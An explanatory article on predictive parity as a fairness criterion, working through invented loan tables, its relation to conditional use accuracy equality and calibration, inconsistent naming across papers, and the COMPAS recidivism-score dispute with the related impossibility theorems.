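# Predictive parity: requiring only equal positive predictive value across groups

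## From conditional use accuracy equality to predictive parity

Predictive parity is a statistical fairness criterion for systems that use predictions to select some people and not others. For example, a bank lends to applicants it predicts will repay, and a court detains defendants before trial if it predicts they will commit a new crime. Predictive parity requires that, among the people selected, the prediction be correct equally often in every group, such as men and women or people of different races. If 80% of the men who receive loans from a bank repay them, then 80% of the women who receive loans from it must repay them too.

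Researchers have proposed dozens of such criteria. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) sorts them into three families, following a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. Independence compares how often a system selects members of each group. Separation compares error rates among people who turn out to behave the same way, such as the share of people who would repay a loan but are refused one, out of all who would repay. Sufficiency compares what people turn out to do after receiving the same decision. Predictive parity belongs to this last family. The name became widely known after 2016, when the company Northpointe used the criterion to defend COMPAS, its score for predicting reoffending, against a charge of racial bias. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) then defined it formally.

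The criterion is easiest to understand as half of something larger, which has the clumsier name of conditional use accuracy equality.

### A table of predictions and outcomes

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. The numbers are invented and include whether refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank would not know. The outcome is 1 for a person who repays or would have repaid, and 0 for a person who defaults or would have defaulted. The base rate, the share of all applicants in a group whose outcome is 1, is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B. The bank lends to 600 people in A and 200 in B, so its selection rates are 0.6 and 0.2.

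| | A: selected | A: refused | A: all | B: selected | B: refused | B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 (repays) | 480 | 120 | 600 | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Outcome 0 (defaults) | 120 | 280 | 400 | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Each group divides into four cells: a (selected, outcome 1), b (refused, outcome 1), c (selected, outcome 0) and d (refused, outcome 0).

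Dividing each cell by its column total gives the rates conditional on the decision. The positive predictive value, or PPV, is a/(a + c), the share of selected people whose outcome is 1. It is 480/600 = 0.8 in group A and 160/200 = 0.8 in group B. The false discovery rate is one minus the PPV, or 0.2 in each group. The negative predictive value, or NPV, is d/(b + d), the share of people not selected whose outcome is 0. It is 280/400 = 0.7 in A and 560/800 = 0.7 in B. The false omission rate, or FOR, is one minus the NPV. It is 0.3 in each group, meaning that three in ten of the people the bank turned away would have repaid.

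The rates computed along the rows differ between the groups. The false negative rate, b/(a + b), is the share of outcome-1 people whom the bank refuses, and it is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. The false positive rate, c/(c + d), is the share of outcome-0 people whom the bank selects, and it is 0.3 in A and about 0.07 in B. These are the error rates of the separation family, and the COMPAS dispute centered on how they can differ widely between groups even when the column rates are equal.

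### The stronger standard

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, worked from a table of this kind. They called the column errors "conditional use error" because a judge or parole board that uses a forecast has only the forecast in hand. The outcome comes later. Conditional use accuracy equality holds when both column accuracies match across groups:

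PPV in group A = PPV in group B

NPV in group A = NPV in group B

For a yes/no prediction, conditional use accuracy equality is the same as sufficiency, the condition that once one knows the prediction, group membership gives no further information about the outcome. The bank meets this condition. In both groups, the chance of repayment is 0.8 for someone who got a loan, and the chance that someone who was refused would have repaid is 0.3.

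Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in the survey *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, state as a proposition that a system satisfying conditional use accuracy equality always satisfies overall accuracy equality, meaning that the share of correct predictions is the same in every group. The loan table is a counterexample. PPV and NPV are the same in both groups, but accuracy is (480 + 280) / 1,000 = 0.76 in group A and (160 + 560) / 1,000 = 0.72 in group B.

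The reason is that overall accuracy is a weighted average, with the selection rate as the weight:

accuracy = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × NPV

Two groups with the same PPV and the same NPV still differ in accuracy if the bank selects them at different rates, unless PPV equals NPV, because accuracy is an average of the two weighted by the selection rate. The same proposition's claim about equal error rates also fails, because accuracy is then an average weighted by the base rates.

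### Dropping the second equation

Predictive parity requires equal PPV in all groups and places no condition on NPV. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, call it a relaxed version of conditional use accuracy equality, which Makhlouf and colleagues prove is equivalent to equal PPV and equal NPV together.

Any system that meets conditional use accuracy equality also meets predictive parity, but the reverse is not true. To show this, we can keep group A fixed and let the bank change how many people it selects from group B, always at a PPV of 0.8.

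| | Selected | Of whom repay | Refused who would have repaid | PPV | NPV | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 480 | 120 | 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.76 |
| Group B, original | 200 | 160 | 240 | 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.72 |
| Group B, fewer loans | 100 | 80 | 320 | 0.8 | 0.644 | 0.66 |
| Group B, more loans | 300 | 240 | 160 | 0.8 | 0.771 | 0.78 |

Predictive parity holds between group A and every one of the three versions of group B. The stronger standard holds only in the first.

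The version with fewer loans is plausible and does not require a worse forecast. The bank could randomly reject half of the 200 people in group B it was going to approve. On average, 80 of the remaining 100 would repay, so the PPV would stay the same, and an audit that checked only predictive parity would not detect the change. The version with more loans is harder to achieve, because the bank has to find another hundred applicants in group B who repay at the same 80% rate, which probably requires better information about them than it had.

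One reason to require equal PPV but not equal NPV is practical. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, point out that a lender usually observes repayment only among the people to whom it lends. It can compute PPV from its own records but not NPV, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay or default. This argument doesn't hold in every setting. When selection means detention, and detention prevents the crime being forecast, a court can compute NPV but not PPV, because it can observe the people it releases but never learns what the people it detained would have done.

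### What fixes the selection rate

The loan example shows that dropping the second equation gives the bank room to move. A short piece of arithmetic shows how much.

Everyone in a group with outcome 1 is either selected or not selected. Write s for the selection rate. The selected people with outcome 1 make up a share s × PPV of the whole group, and the people with outcome 1 who were passed over make up a share (1 − s) × FOR. Add the two:

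base rate = s × PPV + (1 − s) × FOR

For group A this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and for group B it is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use this identity as the starting point for working out which combinations of PPV and FOR a classifier can reach at all. Solved for s, it reads

s = (base rate − FOR) / (PPV − FOR)

The bank does not choose a group's base rate, so once the stronger standard fixes one PPV and one FOR for both groups, each group's selection rate is fixed too. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FOR of 0.3, the bank must select (0.6 − 0.3)/0.5 = 60% of group A and (0.4 − 0.3)/0.5 = 20% of group B. No selection rate would give these values in a group whose base rate was below 0.3 or above 0.8.

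By the formula, the gap in selection rates between two groups under conditional use accuracy equality equals the gap in their base rates divided by (PPV − FOR). This divisor is 1 when prediction is perfect. When prediction is imperfect but better than chance, the divisor is between 0 and 1, so the group with the lower base rate always trails by more in selection rate than in base rate. The two groups of applicants, for example, differ by 20 percentage points in the share who would repay and by 40 points in the share who get a loan.

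Predictive parity constrains PPV but not FOR, so the selection rate s can vary too. With PPV at 0.8, the bank can in principle satisfy the criterion by selecting anywhere from a handful of people in group B to half the group. If it selects half, the 400 people it selects correctly are all the creditworthy people in the group, so the FOR is zero. As s falls towards zero, the FOR rises towards the base rate of 0.4.

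This freedom can work in favour of the group with the lower base rate. The bank could select both groups at the same rate, as the independence family of criteria requires, and keep equal PPV by lending to 200 people in each group, of whom 160 repay. The drawback, as Garg and colleagues show, is that the shares of creditworthy people who get loans must then be inversely proportional to the base rates. Here the bank would reach 160 of the 600 creditworthy people in A (27%) and 160 of the 400 in B (40%). Also requiring equal NPV would rule this arrangement out, because groups with the same s, PPV and FOR must have the same base rate, and A and B do not.

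### Who gets the guarantee

Predictive parity guarantees that the chance a selection is a mistake does not depend on the selected person's group. Equal PPV and equal false discovery rates are the same condition, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes, because the false discovery rate is one minus PPV. In the loan example, one in five approved applicants defaults in both group A and group B.

The effect of a mistaken selection depends on what selection brings. A mistaken loan goes to a borrower who cannot pay it back, while a mistaken inspection or jailing burdens someone without cause. Ruf and Detyniecki use an invented insurer that flags claims as possibly fraudulent. Of 13 flagged claims from men, 6 (46%) are legitimate. Of 8 flagged claims from women, 6 (75%) are legitimate, so a flagged woman is much more likely than a flagged man to be innocent. Predictive parity is the criterion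 that detects this difference. Men and women file fraudulent claims at the same rate in this example, which shows that predictive parity can be violated even when base rates are equal.

Predictive parity guarantees nothing about people who were not selected. In the version where the bank makes only 100 loans in group B, it refuses 120 of the 600 people in group A who would have repaid (20%) and 320 of the 400 in group B (80%), yet predictive parity holds. Makhlouf and colleagues conclude that the criterion should not count as sufficient where fairness depends on false negatives, and they include loans and hiring among those cases. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, explain the gap by noting that different people care about different numbers. A hiring firm wants to know what share of its recruits are qualified, which is PPV, while a qualified applicant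 wants to know how likely a qualified person is to get the job, which PPV does not measure.

A second limit is that PPV is an average over the people selected in a group. The 600 people selected in group A might include 360 who were certain to repay and 240 who each had a 0.5 chance, for an expected 360 + 120 = 480 repayments. The 200 selected in group B might each have had a 0.8 chance. Both groups have a PPV of 0.8, yet the bank took a much larger risk on some people in A than on anyone in B. The equal chance of a mistake therefore applies to a person about whom we know only their group and that they were selected. How much this equality matters morally is a separate and contested question.

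### Which outcome counts as positive

So far, outcome 1 has meant "repays" and the positive prediction has meant "gets a loan", but the mathematics doesn't require this. Berk and colleagues say that the designations are arbitrary. In their tables, "positive" means failing on parole, since that is the event that motivates the assessment.

Suppose the bank's risk department codes default as 1 and treats a refusal as the positive prediction. Its PPV is now the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, which was the NPV in the original coding. Swapping the labels therefore swaps equal PPV and equal NPV. Conditional use accuracy equality is unaffected because it requires both, but predictive parity can hold under one coding and fail under the other. In the version with 100 loans in group B, the loan department reports predictive parity, with a PPV of 0.8 in both groups, while the risk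 department reports a violation for the same 2,000 people, with a PPV of 0.70 against 0.644.

Berk and colleagues give a parole example with invented forecasts. After they adjust the forecasts for men, predictions of success are wrong 40% of the time for both men and women, while predictions of failure are wrong 20% of the time for men and 40% for women. The forecast therefore has predictive parity if success is the "positive" class, but not if failure is.

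This kind of confusion appears in published results. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) trained four models on data from the US National Institute of Justice and tested them against several fairness criteria. Joshi treats "no recidivism" as the positive class, so the paper's predictive parity formula compares people predicted not to reoffend. In Chouldechova's coding, where recidivism is the positive class, that is NPV. Joshi finds no predictive parity violation against Black people in any of the four models, but a separate test of conditional use accuracy equality shows a significant disparity against them in one of the criterion's two halves for three of the models.

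So the verdict depends on which half is called "predictive parity", and it is hard to be certain which half that was. The four disparities that Joshi reports for predictive parity are identical to those for the PPV half of the second test, where the formula instead describes people whom the models expect to reoffend. The two formulas cannot both describe the same figures, so at least one label is wrong.

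### Calibration is a different property

Many systems first produce a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and a decision-maker then selects everyone above a threshold. A score has calibration within groups if, in every group, a share s of the people given the score s have outcome 1. With such a score, three in four applicants who score 0.75 repay, whatever their group. Chouldechova warned that calibration looks very similar to predictive parity, but that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold.

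Garg and colleagues give an example with two groups, orange and blue, of 100 people each and only three scores. The fully calibrated version looks like this.

| Score | Orange: people (repay) | Blue: people (repay) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 (16) | 40 (16) |
| 0.5 | 20 (10) | 40 (20) |
| 0.75 | 40 (30) | 20 (15) |

If the lender approves everyone above 0.49, it approves 60 people in each group. Of the 60 orange borrowers 40 repay, a PPV of 0.67. Of the 60 blue borrowers 35 repay, a PPV of 0.58. The score is calibrated and predictive parity fails. With calibrated scores, the PPV is just the average score of the people above the threshold, and the orange borrowers have more people at 0.75. (The refused applicants happen to match, with 16 of 40 creditworthy in each group, so this is a case where the half that predictive parity discards holds and the half it keeps does not.)

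If the threshold rises to 0.55, only the people at 0.75 get loans. The PPV is then 0.75 in both groups, so predictive parity holds. Conditional use accuracy equality narrowly fails, because 26 of the 60 refused orange applicants (43%) and 36 of the 80 refused blue applicants (45%) would have repaid. The same score passes at one threshold and fails at another, which is why Chouldechova defines predictive parity "at a threshold".

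Benger and Ligett stress that even if the score equals each person's true probability of the outcome, applying a single threshold to everyone generally produces decisions that violate sufficiency. Calibration of the score and sufficiency of the decisions coincide only when the score takes just two values and is itself the decision. Calibration then means that both PPV and NPV are equal across groups.

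Equal PPV does not imply calibration either. With the threshold still at 0.49, suppose that 24 of the 40 blue people at 0.5 repay, and 16 of the 20 at 0.75. Then 40 of the 60 blue borrowers repay, as in the orange group. But a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance of repayment for orange applicants and 60% for blue ones.

### One name, several criteria

Authors use "predictive parity" for at least three different conditions, so readers can easily misapply a result from one paper to another that defines the term differently.

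Chouldechova, Garg and colleagues, Makhlouf and colleagues, and Ruf and Detyniecki all use "predictive parity" to mean equal PPV alone. So does *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which uses "sufficiency" only for equal PPV and equal FOR together. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, avoid the ambiguity by writing "PPV parity" and "FOR parity".

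Other authors use "predictive parity" for both halves of conditional use accuracy equality, equal PPV and equal negative predictive value. Benger and Ligett do, and note in a footnote that some authors use the name for PPV alone. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) defines it over every decision the system can make, on the grounds that people who receive the same award should be equally deserving. Patty and Penn also use the plain name for both halves, which they call "positive" and "negative" predictive parity. The software package *Fairmetrics* (2025) uses the same two labels for its tests.

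| Condition | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Equal PPV only | predictive parity (Chouldechova; Garg and colleagues); positive predictive parity (Patty and Penn); PPV parity (Baumann and colleagues); outcome test (*The Fairness Field Guide*) |
| Equal NPV only | negative predictive parity (Makhlouf and colleagues); FOR parity (Baumann and colleagues); predictive parity in Joshi's formula |
| Equal PPV and equal NPV | conditional use accuracy equality (Berk and colleagues); predictive parity (Benger and Ligett); overall predictive parity (the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, as Garg and colleagues report); sufficiency |

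The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) goes furthest. It defines predictive parity as equal PPV and equal NPV, and lists calibration, test fairness and "no disparate mistreatment" as other names for it. The loan scores above show that calibration differs from predictive parity once a threshold is applied. According to Makhlouf and colleagues, "disparate mistreatment" refers to the error-rate criterion of the separation family, which generally conflicts with predictive parity. Ruf and Detyniecki use separate names but still describe the aim of calibration as equal PPV and NPV, and the orange and blue groups are a counterexample to that too.

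The difference between the first and third rows of the table affects which theorems hold. When base rates differ, groups can have equal selection rates and equal PPV, but they cannot also have equal NPV.

Both senses assume that the system makes a yes/no decision, but many decisions have more options, such as the tiers into which a lender sorts its customers. The usual approach is to test one tier against all the others combined. Grazioso and colleagues object that this lumps unlike categories together and can hide disparities between them, and they propose a version of predictive parity that applies to all the categories directly.

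## COMPAS: equal predictive value as the defence of a recidivism score

The dispute that made predictive parity widely known began on 23 May 2016. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that software used across the United States to predict future crime was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold the software, responded with a critique. Neither side denied the main pattern the other pointed to, but they disagreed about which numbers measure fairness.

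### The score and the records

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

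ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses the scores of people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. The reporters obtained scores for all 18,610 of them through a public records request, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched these to court and jail records by name and date of birth. A check of 400 cases found that just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The comparison of errors required two full years of follow-up, which left 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

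In this data and the rest of this section, "reoffending" means a new arrest within two years, not counting traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. Arrests are a flawed measure of new crimes because the police never identify many offenders.

The reporters also had to turn a ten-point score into a yes/no prediction. They merged "medium" and "high" into one higher-risk category because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones. In this report's terms, a person with a score of 5 or more is selected, selection brings a burden, and the outcome is 1 if the person reoffends.

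| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Selection rate | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| NPV | 65.0% | 71.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

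The accusation rests on the last two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants low risk, compared with 48% of white defendants.

The defence relies on the PPV row. The "higher risk" label was correct for about 63% of the Black defendants who received it and 59% of the white defendants, so if anything it was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

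### What Northpointe claimed

William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan wrote Northpointe's critique, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. "Accuracy equity" refers to how well the score ranks people. Berk and colleagues explain that the company compared the area under the curve, a standard measure of ranking quality, and found it equal for Black and white defendants.

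"Predictive parity" was the more influential half of the title, and later writers have read it in two ways. Chouldechova took it to mean equal PPV, which is now the usual meaning. Berk and colleagues cite the same document under conditional use accuracy equality, which also requires equal NPV.

Northpointe's defence seems to have covered both positive and negative predictive value, although PPV is the one that became famous. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the company accused the reporters of confusing "model errors", its name for the false positive and false negative rates, with "target population errors", the share of people with a given label for whom the label turns out wrong. ProPublica answered that the company was describing the test's positive and negative predictive values.

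The data support equal PPV much better than equal NPV, so it matters which standard the company needed. The PPV gap is 3.8 percentage points, which is only borderline significant even with this many defendants (p is about 0.05), so it is fair to call the two PPVs roughly equal. The NPV gap is 6.1 points, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (p is below 0.001). Among people rated low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended. At this cut-off, COMPAS approximately satisfies predictive parity but fails conditional use accuracy equality.

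Northpointe also objected to the cut-off, arguing that merging "medium" with "high" inflates the false positive rate. Merging does raise the rate, but the gap between the groups remains without it. When the reporters counted only "high" scores as a positive prediction, 16% of Black non-reoffenders and 5% of white ones had the label. Chouldechova adds that the high cut-off some critics preferred conflicts with evidence on the cost of errors. It misses more future offenders, and published estimates put the cost of a false negative at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false positive.

 

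### Why the error rates had to differ

Northpointe called the gap in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. Chouldechova stated this exactly in one equation.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The reoffenders who carry the higher-risk label number N × p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. The non-reoffenders who carry it number N × (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. PPV is the share of right labels among all higher-risk labels, so the ratio of wrong labels to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

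(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The COMPAS figures fit, as they must:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

If PPV and the false negative rate were the same in both groups, the last two factors would be identical, and the ratio of the false positive rates would equal the ratio of the first factors, 1.059 to 0.649. Black non-reoffenders would then get the higher-risk label 1.63 times as often as white ones, however good or bad the score. The actual ratio is 1.91. The lower false negative rate for Black defendants raises it, and their slightly higher PPV lowers it a little.

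Something has to give, and Chouldechova lists the three possibilities. The table works them out by holding white defendants at their actual figures.

| Equal in both groups | What differs |
|---|---|
| PPV (59%) and false positive rate (23%) | False negative rate: 68% Black, 48% white |
| PPV (59%) and false negative rate (48%) | False positive rate: 38% Black, 23% white |
| False positive rate (23%) and false negative rate (48%) | PPV: 70% Black, 59% white |

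The first row would mean rating two-thirds of Black reoffenders low risk, a large loss of accuracy. Chouldechova thinks the first two options may generally be undesirable, since each helps one set of defendants, possibly at the expense of another, and prefers the third in at least some cases. The third gives up predictive parity, though not necessarily by much, since letting PPV differ by even five points allows a wide range of error rates.

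If only PPV must be equal, the equation has an exception whenever the higher-risk label is never wrong, which is a weaker condition than the perfect prediction people usually cite. PPV is then 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in every group, whatever the base rates, even if the label misses half the reoffenders in each group. Requiring equal NPV as well would rule this case out, because the people missed would make up a larger share of the low-risk pool in the group with the higher base rate. No recidivism score comes close to meeting either condition.

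### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time without using a cut-off. They consider three conditions on a score that estimates a probability: calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people with outcome 1 ("balance for the positive class"), and the same average score in both groups for people with outcome 0 ("balance for the negative class"). They prove that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

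The reason takes a few lines. If a score is calibrated in a group, its average over the whole group equals the base rate p. Let y be the average score of the people with outcome 1 and x that of the people with outcome 0. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, or

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. With the Broward base rates, x would have to equal both 1.059 × (1 − y) and 0.649 × (1 − y), which is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0. The score would then have to be 1 for everyone who will reoffend and 0 for everyone else.

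Berk and colleagues treat the two theorems as effectively the same. They are for conditional use accuracy equality, but the difference matters for predictive parity. For a yes/no label, calibration means both equal PPV and equal NPV, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to the stronger standard. Chouldechova's equation needs only equal PPV, so dropping the requirement of equal NPV does not remove the conflict, except in the unrealistic case of a label that is never wrong.

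Kleinberg and colleagues cover scores that have not been divided into categories, which a statement about PPV cannot do. They also point out that their proof applies to human judges who estimate risks, who face the same limits as a computer.

### How much disparity there is to share out

Both theorems are about exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues do prove an approximate version, in which nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but "nearly" there is an unspecified function. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace it with an equation. For a yes/no label it reads

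E × D = w1 × (PPV gap) + w2 × (FOR gap) + (PPV − FOR) × [w3 × (TPR gap) + w4 × (FPR gap)]

TPR is the true positive rate, or one minus the false negative rate. E is the mean squared error when the label is converted to a probability of outcome 1, which is the overall PPV for people with the label and the overall FOR for everyone else. D is the difference between one group's share of the people with outcome 1 and its share of the people with outcome 0. The weights are larger where there are many people and both groups are well represented. Elzayn and Goldin call the left-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

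In the Broward data, Black defendants make up 66.3% of reoffenders and 54.7% of non-reoffenders, so the difference, D, is 0.116. E is 0.226, and the budget is 0.0263.

| Gap (Black minus white) | Size in points | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 3.8 | 14.5% |
| FOR | 6.1 | 29.6% |
| True positive rate | 19.7 | 23.5% |
| False positive rate | 21.4 | 32.4% |

Suppose COMPAS met the full standard of conditional use accuracy equality while keeping its overall PPV of 62%, its overall FOR of 32% and the number of people it labels higher-risk. The first two rows would fall to zero, and the last two would have to account for the whole difference. By the formula for selection rates in the previous section, 65% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants would get the higher-risk label, and the false positive rates would be 51% and 16%. Meeting this stronger version of Northpointe's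 standard would therefore have considerably widened the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica complained about.

The designer of a score can't control D, so the only way to shrink the budget is to predict better. Elzayn and Goldin trained several kinds of model on the COMPAS data, adding more and more input variables, and the total fell in line with the error. When they applied standard fairness corrections instead, reducing one gap tended to widen another, and the loss of accuracy increased the total. For example, penalising a model for unequal average scores among reoffenders made it less well calibrated by group.

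The equation adds gaps with their signs, so a gap against one group can cancel a gap against the other. The total can therefore be small even when individual gaps are large, and it does not show which gap is worst.

### The same pattern in other models

The identities don't determine which group has the higher rate of each error. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, settles this under two conditions. First, a given score corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups, and higher scores correspond to higher rates. (The score need not be a probability, so COMPAS's scale of 1 to 10 is allowed.) Second, the higher the score, the more common it is in one group relative to the other. Then, at every cut-off that selects some people and not others, the group with the higher base rate has a higher selection rate, a higher false positive rate and a lower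 false negative rate. Its PPV is at least as high as the other group's, and its NPV is no higher.

Camp checked both conditions on the COMPAS data and found that they hold, the first approximately. All five predictions agree with the table of Broward figures. Even the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants is in the predicted direction, so we should not have expected exact predictive parity from a score of this kind.

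Camp also derives minimum sizes for the disparities in error rates. Either the ratio of false negative rates must be at least as large as the ratio of base rates, or the ratio of false positive rates must be at least as large as the ratio of the shares who do not reoffend. Both conditions hold in Broward County, where the ratio of false negative rates is 1.70 against 1.31 for base rates, and the ratio of false positive rates is 1.91 against 1.25 for the shares who do not reoffend.

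Other recidivism models show the same pattern. Joshi tested whether such gaps in the four models described earlier exceed what chance would produce. The method splits the data into 250 parts, trains each model 250 times with a different part held out, and compares the average error rates of Black and white people across the held-out parts. Among people who did not reoffend, all four models were more likely to predict reoffending for Black people than for white people, by 4.2 to 8.8 percentage points. The gap in Broward County was much larger, at 21 points.

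All these gaps were highly significant, but so was an NPV gap of 0.8 points, so significance is a weak guide to importance here. The test also probably overstates how certain the results are, because any two of the 250 versions of a model share nearly all their training data.

### The judge's question and the defendant's

This mathematics does not settle who was right in 2016. In its reply that July, ProPublica conceded that one would expect a higher share of Black defendants to get the higher-risk label, given their higher rate of new arrests, but called this "not the whole story".

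A judge who has a label and wants to know how much to trust it needs the PPV and NPV. Northpointe dismissed the other figures as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". Equal predictive values can also be defended as fair, because they remove an incentive to treat people with the same score differently by race. Kleinberg and colleagues note that decision-makers would have this incentive if the same score meant different risks in different groups.

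In Broward County, a defendant who would not go on to reoffend had a 45% chance of being labelled higher-risk if Black and a 23% chance if white. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The law professor Danielle Citron argued that due process exists to protect people from false accusation, and considered a 40% error rate "skewed against a subordinated group" indefensible.

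ProPublica's replies mixed up the two questions twice. In one reply, ProPublica wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", against 23% of white ones, but those are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the share misclassified was higher for white defendants. The *Technical Response* also claims that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, which contradicts the reporters' own PPV figures.

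The second slip comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. It measures how much a higher-risk label should raise the estimated odds of reoffending from the base rate, and it is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. White defendants start from lower odds (0.65 against 1.06), so their odds remain lower even after the larger increase: 0.65 × 2.23 is about 1.45, and 1.06 × 1.61 is about 1.7. These odds correspond to PPVs of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants.

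The harm from the false positive gap depends on how courts use the label. Chouldechova imagines a rule that gives the longest permitted sentence to everyone with a higher-risk label and the shortest to everyone else. The average difference in sentence between Black and white people who would not reoffend is then the length of the permitted range multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a range of 12 months, the Broward gap would add about two and a half months to the average sentence of Black defendants who would not reoffend. Black defendants who would reoffend would also serve a little over two months longer on average than white ones, because a larger share of them get the higher-risk label.

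Chouldechova then applied Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges to the Broward defendants and found longer average sentences for Black defendants in both groups at every level of offence except the most serious, which had too few cases to tell. The result was similar when sentences rose gradually with the score. If a high score brought extra help instead of a longer sentence, the same error rates would mean that COMPAS more often overlooked white people who needed it.

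The main objection to the defendant's figure, the false positive rate, is that it depends on who else is in the data. Camp imagines a county where the police arrest Black residents far more often for minor offences, which adds many low-risk Black defendants to the records. If 1,000 people joined the 3,696 in the Broward table, all rated low risk and none reoffending, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 45% to 29%. No one rated higher risk would be better off, and the improvement would come from unfair policing. PPV would stay at 63%, because it counts only people rated higher risk.

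This shows that a smaller false positive gap need not mean fairer treatment, but it doesn't show that the Broward gap is harmless. Chouldechova found that considerable gaps remain among defendants with few prior offences and among those facing only misdemeanour charges. The unadjusted odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black non-reoffenders as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. The remaining gap might reflect questionnaire answers that the analysis left out, differences in how likely the two groups are to be arrested again, or something less defensible.

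The dispute is over what people can fairly demand of a prediction. A judge has to rely on the evidence available at the time, which cannot include whether the defendant will reoffend. Defendants who will not reoffend are harmed when they are wrongly labelled higher risk, and in Broward County this happened to Black defendants in that group about twice as often as to white defendants. Predictive parity addresses the judge's concern by requiring a higher-risk label to be equally reliable across groups, but it does not address this difference in errors.

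Predictive values can also be equal across groups but low for all of them. COMPAS has a separate score for violent reoffending, and its PPV was 21% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. About four in five of the people it marked as higher risk were not arrested for a violent crime in the next two years.

### If people respond to the prediction

Both theorems take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop this assumption. In their model each person chooses whether to comply with a rule, such as paying a tax, and compliance has a private cost that varies from person to person. A noisy signal of the choice then leads to a favourable or unfavourable decision. Penn and Patty call the difference in value between the two decisions the "stakes". A person complies if

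cost ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

where the rates are the chances of a favourable decision for people who comply and for people who do not. The base rate is the share of the group whose costs fall below this line, so an institution can change it by changing the stakes.

The proof builds a fair system in which the institution first adds randomness to its decisions until both groups face the same error rates, then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share complies. Because the groups now have equal base rates and error rates, their tables of predictions and outcomes are identical, so their PPV and NPV are also equal.

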